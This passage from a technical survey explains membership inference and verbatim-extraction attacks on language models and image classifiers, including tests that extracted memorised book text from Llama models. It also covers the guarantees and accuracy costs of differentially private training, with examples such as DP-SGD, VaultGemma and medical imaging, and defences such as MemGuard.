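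Even an attacker who can train reference models has to adapt the method for language models. A classifier gives one confidence value for the correct label, whereas a language model gives a probability for every token, and these probabilities depend on one another. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) found in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that the likelihood-ratio attack misses much of the evidence if it reduces a text to its average loss. Modelling the dependencies between tokens raised the true-positive rate as much as 87.5-fold at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They tested a small network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned language model, so it is not known how much this would help identify pre-training data.

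### Tests that an attacker could pass without the model

Early reports were much more encouraging. By 2024, several teams had published attacks on pre-trained models with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9. The teams usually had no random sample of text held out by the developer, so they assembled a substitute afterwards. In the WikiMIA test set, the members were Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members were pages from 2023 or later.

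Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such tests could not measure membership leakage. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query the model. One searched each WikiMIA page for dates and classified the page as a member if none was later than 2022. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack. Another, based on the words in each page, identified 94.7%.

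| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers from two successive months | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

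The last row is from a test set meant to avoid the problem by using papers from just before and just after the end of data collection. The vocabulary still changed within a month. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase used in submissions to a particular conference.

Duan and colleagues had measured the same effect by changing only the non-members. They attacked the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. When members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, no attack had an AUC above 0.6, except on GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack against the largest model scored 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model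 scored 0.796.

These results from 2024 show only that the tests could not determine whether the published attacks obtained any information from the models.

### Cleaner comparisons

Researchers then needed members and non-members that differed only in membership. Removing non-members that resemble the training data doesn't achieve this, because the remaining non-members are unusually easy to tell apart from members. When Duan and colleagues removed them as an experiment, the AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.690 to 0.908.

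*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in June, offers a neater solution that uses the order of training. Some developers publish their training data, the shuffled order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. Text used before a checkpoint is a member for that checkpoint, and text used after it is a non-member. Because the order is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues confirmed this with blind classifiers, whose AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505.

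| Models | Parameters | AUCs of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 0.490 to 0.521 |

None of these results differs significantly from chance. However, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error was about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. The attacks also used little compute, since they did not require training reference models. The benchmark therefore shows that low-compute attacks fail on typical documents, but not whether stronger attacks would fail too.

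Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web text, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models. In the most realistic set-up, each model made one pass through its data and had 20 training tokens per parameter. The AUC was always above chance but never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made the attack stronger, as Duan and colleagues had found. One model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

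An AUC of that size is weak evidence about whether any single document was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members, compared with half of all the candidates. With nine non-members for every member, the same error rates would have meant that only about 22% of these verdicts were correct. Many individual verdicts were also close to random and could change if the team retrained the target model on the same data in a different order.

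### One document and a collection of documents

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reported a still more careful experiment. They reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty for the model, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

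Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. One document from each pair was inserted once into the training data, which raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly had an effect. But the effect varied so much between documents that an attack with a single threshold found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Allowing for the random variation between tokens in each document raised this to 8.8%.

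The quality of the reference model made a large difference. The right-hand column below shows how many matched pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The public checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
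| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Membership is easier to test for a collection than for a single document because the random differences between documents average out. A publisher with a few dozen articles may therefore be able to run a workable test even if the author of one article cannot, provided that the publisher also has comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use.

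Some documents were much easier to detect than the average. With a separate threshold for each document type, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection also rose with the number of copies, from 6% for papers inserted once to 14% for two copies, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

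An attack can have an AUC of 0.767 and still miss 96% of members at a tolerable rate of false alarms. For this reason, Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a position paper from November, object to relying on accuracy and AUC. They call for a standard benchmark that uses several measures and accounts for differences between types of model. They base their case on a review of four earlier studies. They are wrong to say that Hayes and colleagues split their data after training, since that team split it at random before training. But their main point agrees with what Carlini's team argued about image classifiers, and the figures from the OLMo 2 experiment support it.

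### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning reverses most of the conditions that protect pre-training data. The dataset is small, the model usually passes through it several times, and the attacker can often use the public model the developer started from as an excellent reference model. The data is also more likely to be private, such as a company's documents or a clinic's notes.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared the fine-tuned model's loss with the original model's on each token. The largest improvements were poor evidence of membership because they came from technical terms and other words common throughout the dataset, which the fine-tuned model also predicted better in documents it had not seen. A few such words could dominate a document's average. Their attack therefore slides short windows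 along the text and counts how many favour membership, which limits the influence of any single word.

Across eleven datasets, this attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. This makes membership inference a practical concern for anyone who fine-tunes a model on confidential records, though an attacker would still miss most members.

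### Extracting text word for word

An extraction attack tries to make a model reproduce its training text. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a version of this test to 14 publicly downloadable models, using 200 books.

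They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual token probabilities, so it is tiny unless nearly all of them are high. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the passage's probability would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through the whole book.

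The table gives the share of each of two books that lay within passages above a given probability. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is one of the best-known novels in the sample, and *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
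| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but almost all of both novels. Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* by giving the model just the book's opening words.

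A model can sometimes generate a text it has not memorised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may correctly answer an arithmetic question it has never seen, and that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost anything. Cooper and colleagues addressed this objection by testing books that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, no passage came anywhere near the threshold except the standard copyright notice and popular quotations. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the extracted pages of *Harry Potter*.

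### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues used a method similar to the random-label experiments to measure the total amount a model can memorise. They trained small language models on random token sequences and used the improvement over guessing to calculate how many bits the models had stored. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

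That number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels. Both figures describe what particular training runs achieved, so neither is a proven upper limit.

A large model can store only a tiny part of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Based on experiments with ordinary text, they predict that most modern language models are trained on too much data for membership inference to work reliably on the average document.

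By the same arithmetic, a large model has ample room for a few books. If a novel has 100,000 tokens, and storing it takes 3 bits per token beyond what the model could predict anyway, the novel takes up 300,000 bits. That is roughly a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Why weak membership signals and verbatim recall can coexist

The OLMo 2 experiment helps show how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Raising each token's probability by 2.2% roughly triples the probability of a 50-token passage, since 1.022⁵⁰ is about 3. If the model would otherwise have given each token a 10% probability, the passage's probability rises from 1 in 10⁵⁰ to about 3 in 10⁵⁰. A statistical test on a long document might detect that change, but users would almost certainly never see the passage in the model's output.

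A model generally has to see a text many times before it can recall it verbatim. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. A famous novel may appear on the web in many copies and thousands of quotations, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that this duplication was one reason some popular books were so thoroughly memorised. An average over millions of documents, most of which appear once, is a poor guide to these exceptions.

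The tests also measure different things. A membership test is meant to detect the effect of including one particular document. As in the near-duplicate experiment by Meeus and colleagues, that effect can be small even when the model reproduces the text closely, because other copies remain in the data.

A successful membership attack also does not mean that an attacker can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues checked the 713 members that their attack ranked highest. Even for the easiest of these to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the next 50 tokens exactly. A developer who wants to know what a model might reveal therefore has to test for both membership and extraction.

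### Membership tests as proof

A membership test is useful in a dispute over copyright or data only if its false-positive rate is low, meaning that it would rarely give the same result for a model trained without the disputed document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. (The lead author is Jie Zhang, not the Chiyuan Zhang of the random-label experiments.) Measuring the rate would require retraining the model without the document, and outsiders know neither the full dataset nor the training procedure.

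One substitute is to run the test on other documents that the developer certainly did not use, but if those are newer, the blind-baseline problem returns. An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but a model can learn about the published text from other sources. Jie Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book.

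Similar documents can mislead a test in the same way. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble members, and warned that a defendant could use this to discredit an auditor in court. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some scientific papers also raised the probability of other, unseen papers, and this effect was larger than the extra effect of including a paper itself in training. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unseen papers with StackExchange posts as the non-members, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

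Even when the false-positive rate is known, the reliability of an attack's accusations depends on the share of members among the candidates. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic attack on OLMo 2 was right in 79% of its accusations when half of the candidates were members, but in only 17% when one in twenty was.

A sounder method requires preparation before publication. A newspaper could hide a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, in the code of a web page, where readers will not see it. If the test asks whether the canary ranks among the model's top *k* choices out of *N* possible numbers, its false-positive rate is at most

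*k* / *N*

A number that ranks in the top 1% gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, even if the tester doesn't know how the developer trained the model. The guarantee fails if the number was not chosen at random, or if someone copied it to other pages. A watermark, which uses a secret key to choose certain words and makes them slightly more frequent in a text, works on a similar principle. Neither method helps an author whose work is already online without a random number or watermark.

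For those authors, extraction is usually the better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. However, it does not identify which copy the developer used. Cooper and colleagues tested Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The few passages they could extract were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. An author who relies on extraction therefore needs passages that appear nowhere else.

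## Differential privacy: the guarantee and its cost

A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. Differential privacy limits how much any attack, including one nobody has invented yet, can reveal about whether a particular record was in the training data. It usually makes the model less accurate and training more expensive.

### The inequality

Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Let *M* be a training procedure, including its random choices. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models satisfy

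Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 2,981 when ε is 8. Either dataset can be the one with the extra record, so the inequality holds in both directions.

The term δ allows for rare exceptions. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* records, because a δ of 1/*n* would permit a program that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. Such a program satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, although it exposes somebody every time.

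### A limit on every membership test

Suppose an attacker has a rule for deciding, from the trained model, whether the odd-looking melanoma was in the clinic's data. Let *S* be the set of models for which the rule gives the verdict "member". The probability of landing in *S* is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the melanoma was in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not. The inequality then becomes

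TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The attacker may inspect every parameter and train any number of reference models. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who controls all the other training records. None of this weakens the guarantee, because anything computed from the model alone has the same guarantee as the model. This property is called post-processing.

Yeom and colleagues used the guarantee to limit the membership advantage, TPR − FPR. With δ = 0, they proved that it is at most e^ε − 1. That limit is above 1 once ε passes 0.69, so it says nothing about most private training in practice. Using the inequality in both directions gives a tighter one. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives

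advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR

The same argument applies to "non-member" verdicts, which are correct at a rate of 1 − FPR and wrong at a rate of 1 − TPR:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − TPR)

Since FPR + 1 − TPR equals 1 − advantage, adding the two lines gives 2 × advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − advantage), and therefore

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The table gives the resulting limits with δ = 0. A δ of 0.00001 would add only 0.001 percentage points to most entries in the last column.

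| ε | Largest possible advantage | Most guesses that can be right, with equal numbers of members and non-members | Most members an attack can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 an attacker could still be right 73% of the time, but the guarantee limits confident claims of membership much more tightly. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 30 times as many as ε = 1 would allow. The guarantee also caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. The ratio of 20 for the melanoma raised an attacker's estimate of membership from 10% to 69%. A ratio of 2.7 would raise it to at most 23%.

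At ε = 8 the bound barely limits how successful an attack could be. But the bound describes the worst case, so attacks on models trained at this ε may still fail. Researchers use audits to measure how close real attacks come to the bound.

### Random labels and memorisation scores

The same inequality limits memorisation. If *S* is the set of models that classify a record correctly, the record's memorisation score is the difference between the two probabilities, so at ε = 1 no score can exceed 0.46.

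Of the networks trained on the bobsled photograph, 95% labelled it correctly, compared with 30% of those trained without it. For the correct answers to differ this much, ε must be at least ln(0.95/0.30), or about 1.2. The wrong answers set a higher minimum. They are 14 times as common without the photograph (70% against 5%), so ε must be at least ln(0.70/0.05), or about 2.6. With the same 30% baseline, an ε of 1 would allow at most 74% of networks trained on the photograph to label it correctly.

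A network that never trained on a CIFAR-10 image matches its random label with probability 0.1. If δ = 0, training on the image can raise this probability to at most 0.1 × e^ε, so the expected training accuracy on random labels is at most 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. The small Inception network in the 2016 experiments reached 100%, with or without weight decay. Feldman proved more generally that the probability of fitting a label is at most e^ε times the probability of the most likely label given the rest of the data, plus δ. This bound holds even if differential privacy protects only the labels.

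Differential privacy with a small ε is therefore a regulariser that provably prevents a network from fitting noise. At ε = 8, though, the limit on random-label accuracy is 99.97%, which is too high to rule out anything that Zhang and colleagues observed.

### Training with DP-SGD

DP-SGD limits each example's effect on the parameters and hides what remains with noise. Each step of training works as follows:

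1. Choose training examples at random, including each one independently with the same probability.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each chosen example.
3. Clip each gradient *g*. If its length ‖g‖ is greater than a limit *C*, scale it down to length *C*. In symbols, replace *g* with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by the expected number of examples.
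5. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, according to this noisy average.

Suppose the clinic's network had only two parameters and was trained with *C* = 4, σ = 4 and 600 photographs per step, the values Abadi and colleagues used in one of their MNIST experiments. The network's prediction for the odd-looking melanoma is badly wrong, and the gradient for that photograph is (6, 8). Its length is √(36 + 64) = 10, so DP-SGD divides it by 2.5 to get (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. A textbook mole has a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), and DP-SGD leaves it unchanged because its length is only 0.5.

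The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 16, four times the most that any photograph can contribute. But if all 600 photographs push a parameter in the same direction by an average of 0.5, together they contribute 300, far more than the noise. The network can therefore learn what many photographs have in common, while the noise hides the effect of any one of them.

A low limit *C* distorts the average by shrinking the gradients of unusual examples, but a high one requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

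### Privacy accounting

Every step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest rule is to add up ε and δ across all the steps, so ten steps with ε = 0.1 each would give ε = 1. Over thousands of steps, this total far overstates the loss, because each record is absent from most steps and each step uses fresh noise, so evidence that happens to point towards membership at one step often points away from it at another.

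Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical contribution was the moments accountant, a better method for tracking privacy loss. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a record and its probability without that record. The loss is random because the outcome depends on the noise. The accountant tracks a series of averages, called moments, that describe how often the loss is large. Limits on these moments add up across steps, and the total converts into an ε for any chosen δ.

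For training with 1% of the data in each step, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34 after 10,000 steps, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The training was identical in each comparison, so the lower values came entirely from a better proof. An ε of 9.34 rules out almost no attack. With an ε of 1.26, an attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data, when both answers are equally likely, can be right at most 78% of the time.

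The choice of privacy accountant also complicates comparisons between papers. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, warn that a tighter accountant can make an unchanged method look better, and ask researchers to report which one they used. Testing several training settings on the private data also adds to the privacy loss, and developers need to include this in the total.

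### What image classifiers lose

On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues' network had a test accuracy of 98.3% without privacy. With δ = 0.00001, it reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10, from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. The team trained the early layers of these CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100, which it treated as public.

For several years, few researchers tried private training on larger datasets. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) attributed this to slow software and losses of accuracy that could make a model unusable. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reported considerably better results with larger networks, much larger batches and several altered copies of each image per step. DeepMind (2022) described the same line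 of work, including a test in which only the final stage of training was private. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists 39.2% as the best accuracy achieved on ImageNet without public data, a result Sander and colleagues published in 2023.

| Dataset | Public data used | Reported | Test accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, for the early layers | 2016 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 2022 | 81.4% |
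| ImageNet | None | 2022 | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | None | 2023 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | Another image dataset, for the whole network | 2022 | 86.7% |

Private training from scratch is still far less accurate than ordinary training, which exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 and reached 78% on ImageNet with the Inception network of 2016. A stricter guarantee lowers accuracy further. At ε = 1, the CIFAR-10 result from 2022 falls to 56.4%, according to *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). That paper's own method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but it protects only the images, not the labels. In medical data, the label is often the diagnosis. Without label protection, the limit on fitting random labels also no longer applies.

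Public pre-training appears to recover most of the accuracy lost to differential privacy, as the ImageNet result of 86.7% shows. However, the guarantee then covers only the private data used for fine-tuning, so people in the pre-training data have no protection. Popular tests may also exaggerate the benefit, because their "private" images resemble the public ones. Mokhtari and colleagues found that a large model pre-trained on web images could correctly classify nearly all of CIFAR-10 without training on it, but performed close to chance on retinal scans.

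They then tested private training on 35,126 retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, no public data | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Fixed image filters with a small trained network, no public data | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
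| Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Privacy lowered the score of the best of these networks by about 3 points at ε = 8 and 14 at ε = 1. The best published model without privacy scores 95.1%, so much of the remaining shortfall comes from the choice of network and training method. On CheXpert, which has about six times as many images, the network with fixed filters scored 78.2% at ε = 1 and 79.7% at ε = 8. The stricter guarantee lowered the score much less there, probably because noise matters less when more patients contribute to each pattern.

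Knolle and colleagues are optimistic about medical uses, citing research in which strong guarantees hardly reduced accuracy, but the retinal results are a reason for caution. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that the techniques behind the progress on CIFAR-10 gave inconsistent results on medical images, so a hospital would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data.

### VaultGemma and the cost of computing

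VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release in 2025, it was the largest such model with publicly available parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

DP-SGD is slower than ordinary training because it computes a separate gradient for every example, and it also needs huge batches. The noise added at each step does not depend on the batch size, so it is smaller relative to the combined gradient when the batch is larger. Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. The model is small by current standards, but it processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion.

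| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from the data and training recipe, which VaultGemma took from the older Gemma 2.

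In return, the team detected no memorisation. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and the model never reproduced the next 50, even when the test allowed 10% of the text to differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

### Private models and facts

VaultGemma's largest loss in the table was on factual questions. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles, used another model to split each article into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles.

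They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. For articles about AI, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter setting of ε = 8, where the new articles produced no measurable gain in factual accuracy.

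A private model is not supposed to learn details found in only one record, because the training procedure has no way to separate obscure facts from personal secrets. But the private models tested filled the gaps with false statements instead of omitting the missing details. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spread probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Human reviewers of a small sample also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

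Repeating a fact in the training data helps a model learn it under differential privacy, but perhaps not enough. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data when it was fine-tuned without privacy. With private fine-tuning at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances. These thresholds probably overstate the problem for large datasets, since the experiment used only a few facts and small datasets are the hardest to train on privately. The results still suggest that a hospital could not rely on private fine-tuning to teach a model about a treatment mentioned in only a few patients' notes.

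### Who loses the most accuracy

For the same reason, privacy reduces accuracy more for rare groups. Feldman's theorem shows that accuracy on long-tailed data can depend on memorising rare examples, and a small ε prevents that memorisation. With ten classes, guaranteeing privacy for the labels at ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) reduces accuracy as much as capping memorisation scores at 0.5. In Feldman's two-group example, that cap reduced accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. Feldman notes that Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov observed such unequal losses in experiments with private training.

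The limit loosens as a subgroup grows. If each record has a guarantee of ε, a set of *k* records has a guarantee of only *k*ε, so the model can respond more strongly to five similar patients than to one. This is how private training can learn anything, and why collecting more examples of a rare disease reduces the accuracy lost to privacy.

Feldman suggests that developers could use a weaker privacy setting for groups that would otherwise lose too much accuracy, if the gain justified the extra risk. This would be a hard choice in medicine, because Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed records. The patients who would gain the most accuracy from a weaker guarantee may therefore also be those who most need protection.

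### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it does not hide facts about the whole population, such as which pattern on a scan usually means a certain disease. Yeom and colleagues make the same distinction for attribute inference, in which an attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to guess the rest. They count only how much better the attacker does on training records than on other records from the population. They also prove that any such advantage implies some success at membership inference, which differential privacy limits.

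In practice, the guarantee covers whatever unit the developer chose, which is often a single record rather than all of a person's records. If a patient has three scans, each protected at ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 3, and an attacker's maximum accuracy on balanced membership guesses rises from 73% to 95%. The mammography dataset that Knolle and colleagues used has more than 18 images per patient on average, and the combined limit for a patient with that many would be meaningless. This is why guesses about a few patients in their study could exceed the single-record limit at ε = 1.

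VaultGemma's guarantee has the same limitation. The model's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. For a sequence that appeared seven times, the combined ε could be as high as 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of more than a million. A long document may also span several sequences.

The remedy is to make the person the unit of protection. DP-SGD can do this by selecting patients instead of records at each step and clipping each patient's combined gradient. This usually reduces accuracy further, because the same noise now has to mask all of a patient's records instead of one. The developer also has to know which records belong to the same person. The skin dataset in the clinical study has no patient identifiers, and for text collected from the web, nobody has a list of every page that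 mentions a particular person.

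## Attacks as tests of defences and of private training

A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on what a model can leak, and an attack gives a lower limit, because the model leaks at least as much as the attack recovers. Researchers therefore use membership attacks to test defences that have no proof and to check private training. If an attack on a privately trained model recovers more than the proof allows, there is an error in the proof or the software.

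### Defences aimed at the attacker

*MemGuard*, a defence by Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, leaves the trained model alone and alters its answers. The attack model in a shadow-model attack is itself a classifier, and small, carefully chosen changes to an input can mislead most classifiers. The defence has two phases:

1. The defender trains a membership classifier of their own and searches for a change to the confidence values that makes this classifier's verdict a coin toss. The new values must still add up to 1, and the predicted class must stay the same.
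2. The defender applies the change with a certain probability, chosen to keep the average distortion within a budget.

Suppose the clinic's network returns (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) for a photograph, and the search finds (0.30, 0.55, 0.15). The sizes of the three changes add up to 0.88, so with a budget of 0.44 the defender can apply them half the time. The diagnosis is melanoma with or without the changes. The defender does not know which classifier an attacker will use, but a change that misleads one classifier often misleads others.

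Adversarial regularisation, the subject of *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018), changes the training instead. The network trains alongside a membership classifier that tries to recognise members from the network's confidence values. The network minimises

prediction loss + λ × success of the membership classifier

where a larger λ gives privacy more weight. The hope is that a network which learns to fool this opponent will also fool real attackers.

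### Attacks that need only labels

Both defences act on confidence values, so an attacker can try to do without those values. The attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) used only the predicted label. It submitted many slightly altered copies of a record and counted how often the label changed. If the clinic's network still predicts "melanoma" for 95 of 100 noisy copies of a photograph, the photograph is probably far from the boundary where the prediction changes, which suggests that the network trained on it.

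In a two-class logistic regression model, this distance contains the same information as the confidence *p*. With weights *w*, the distance from the boundary is

log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

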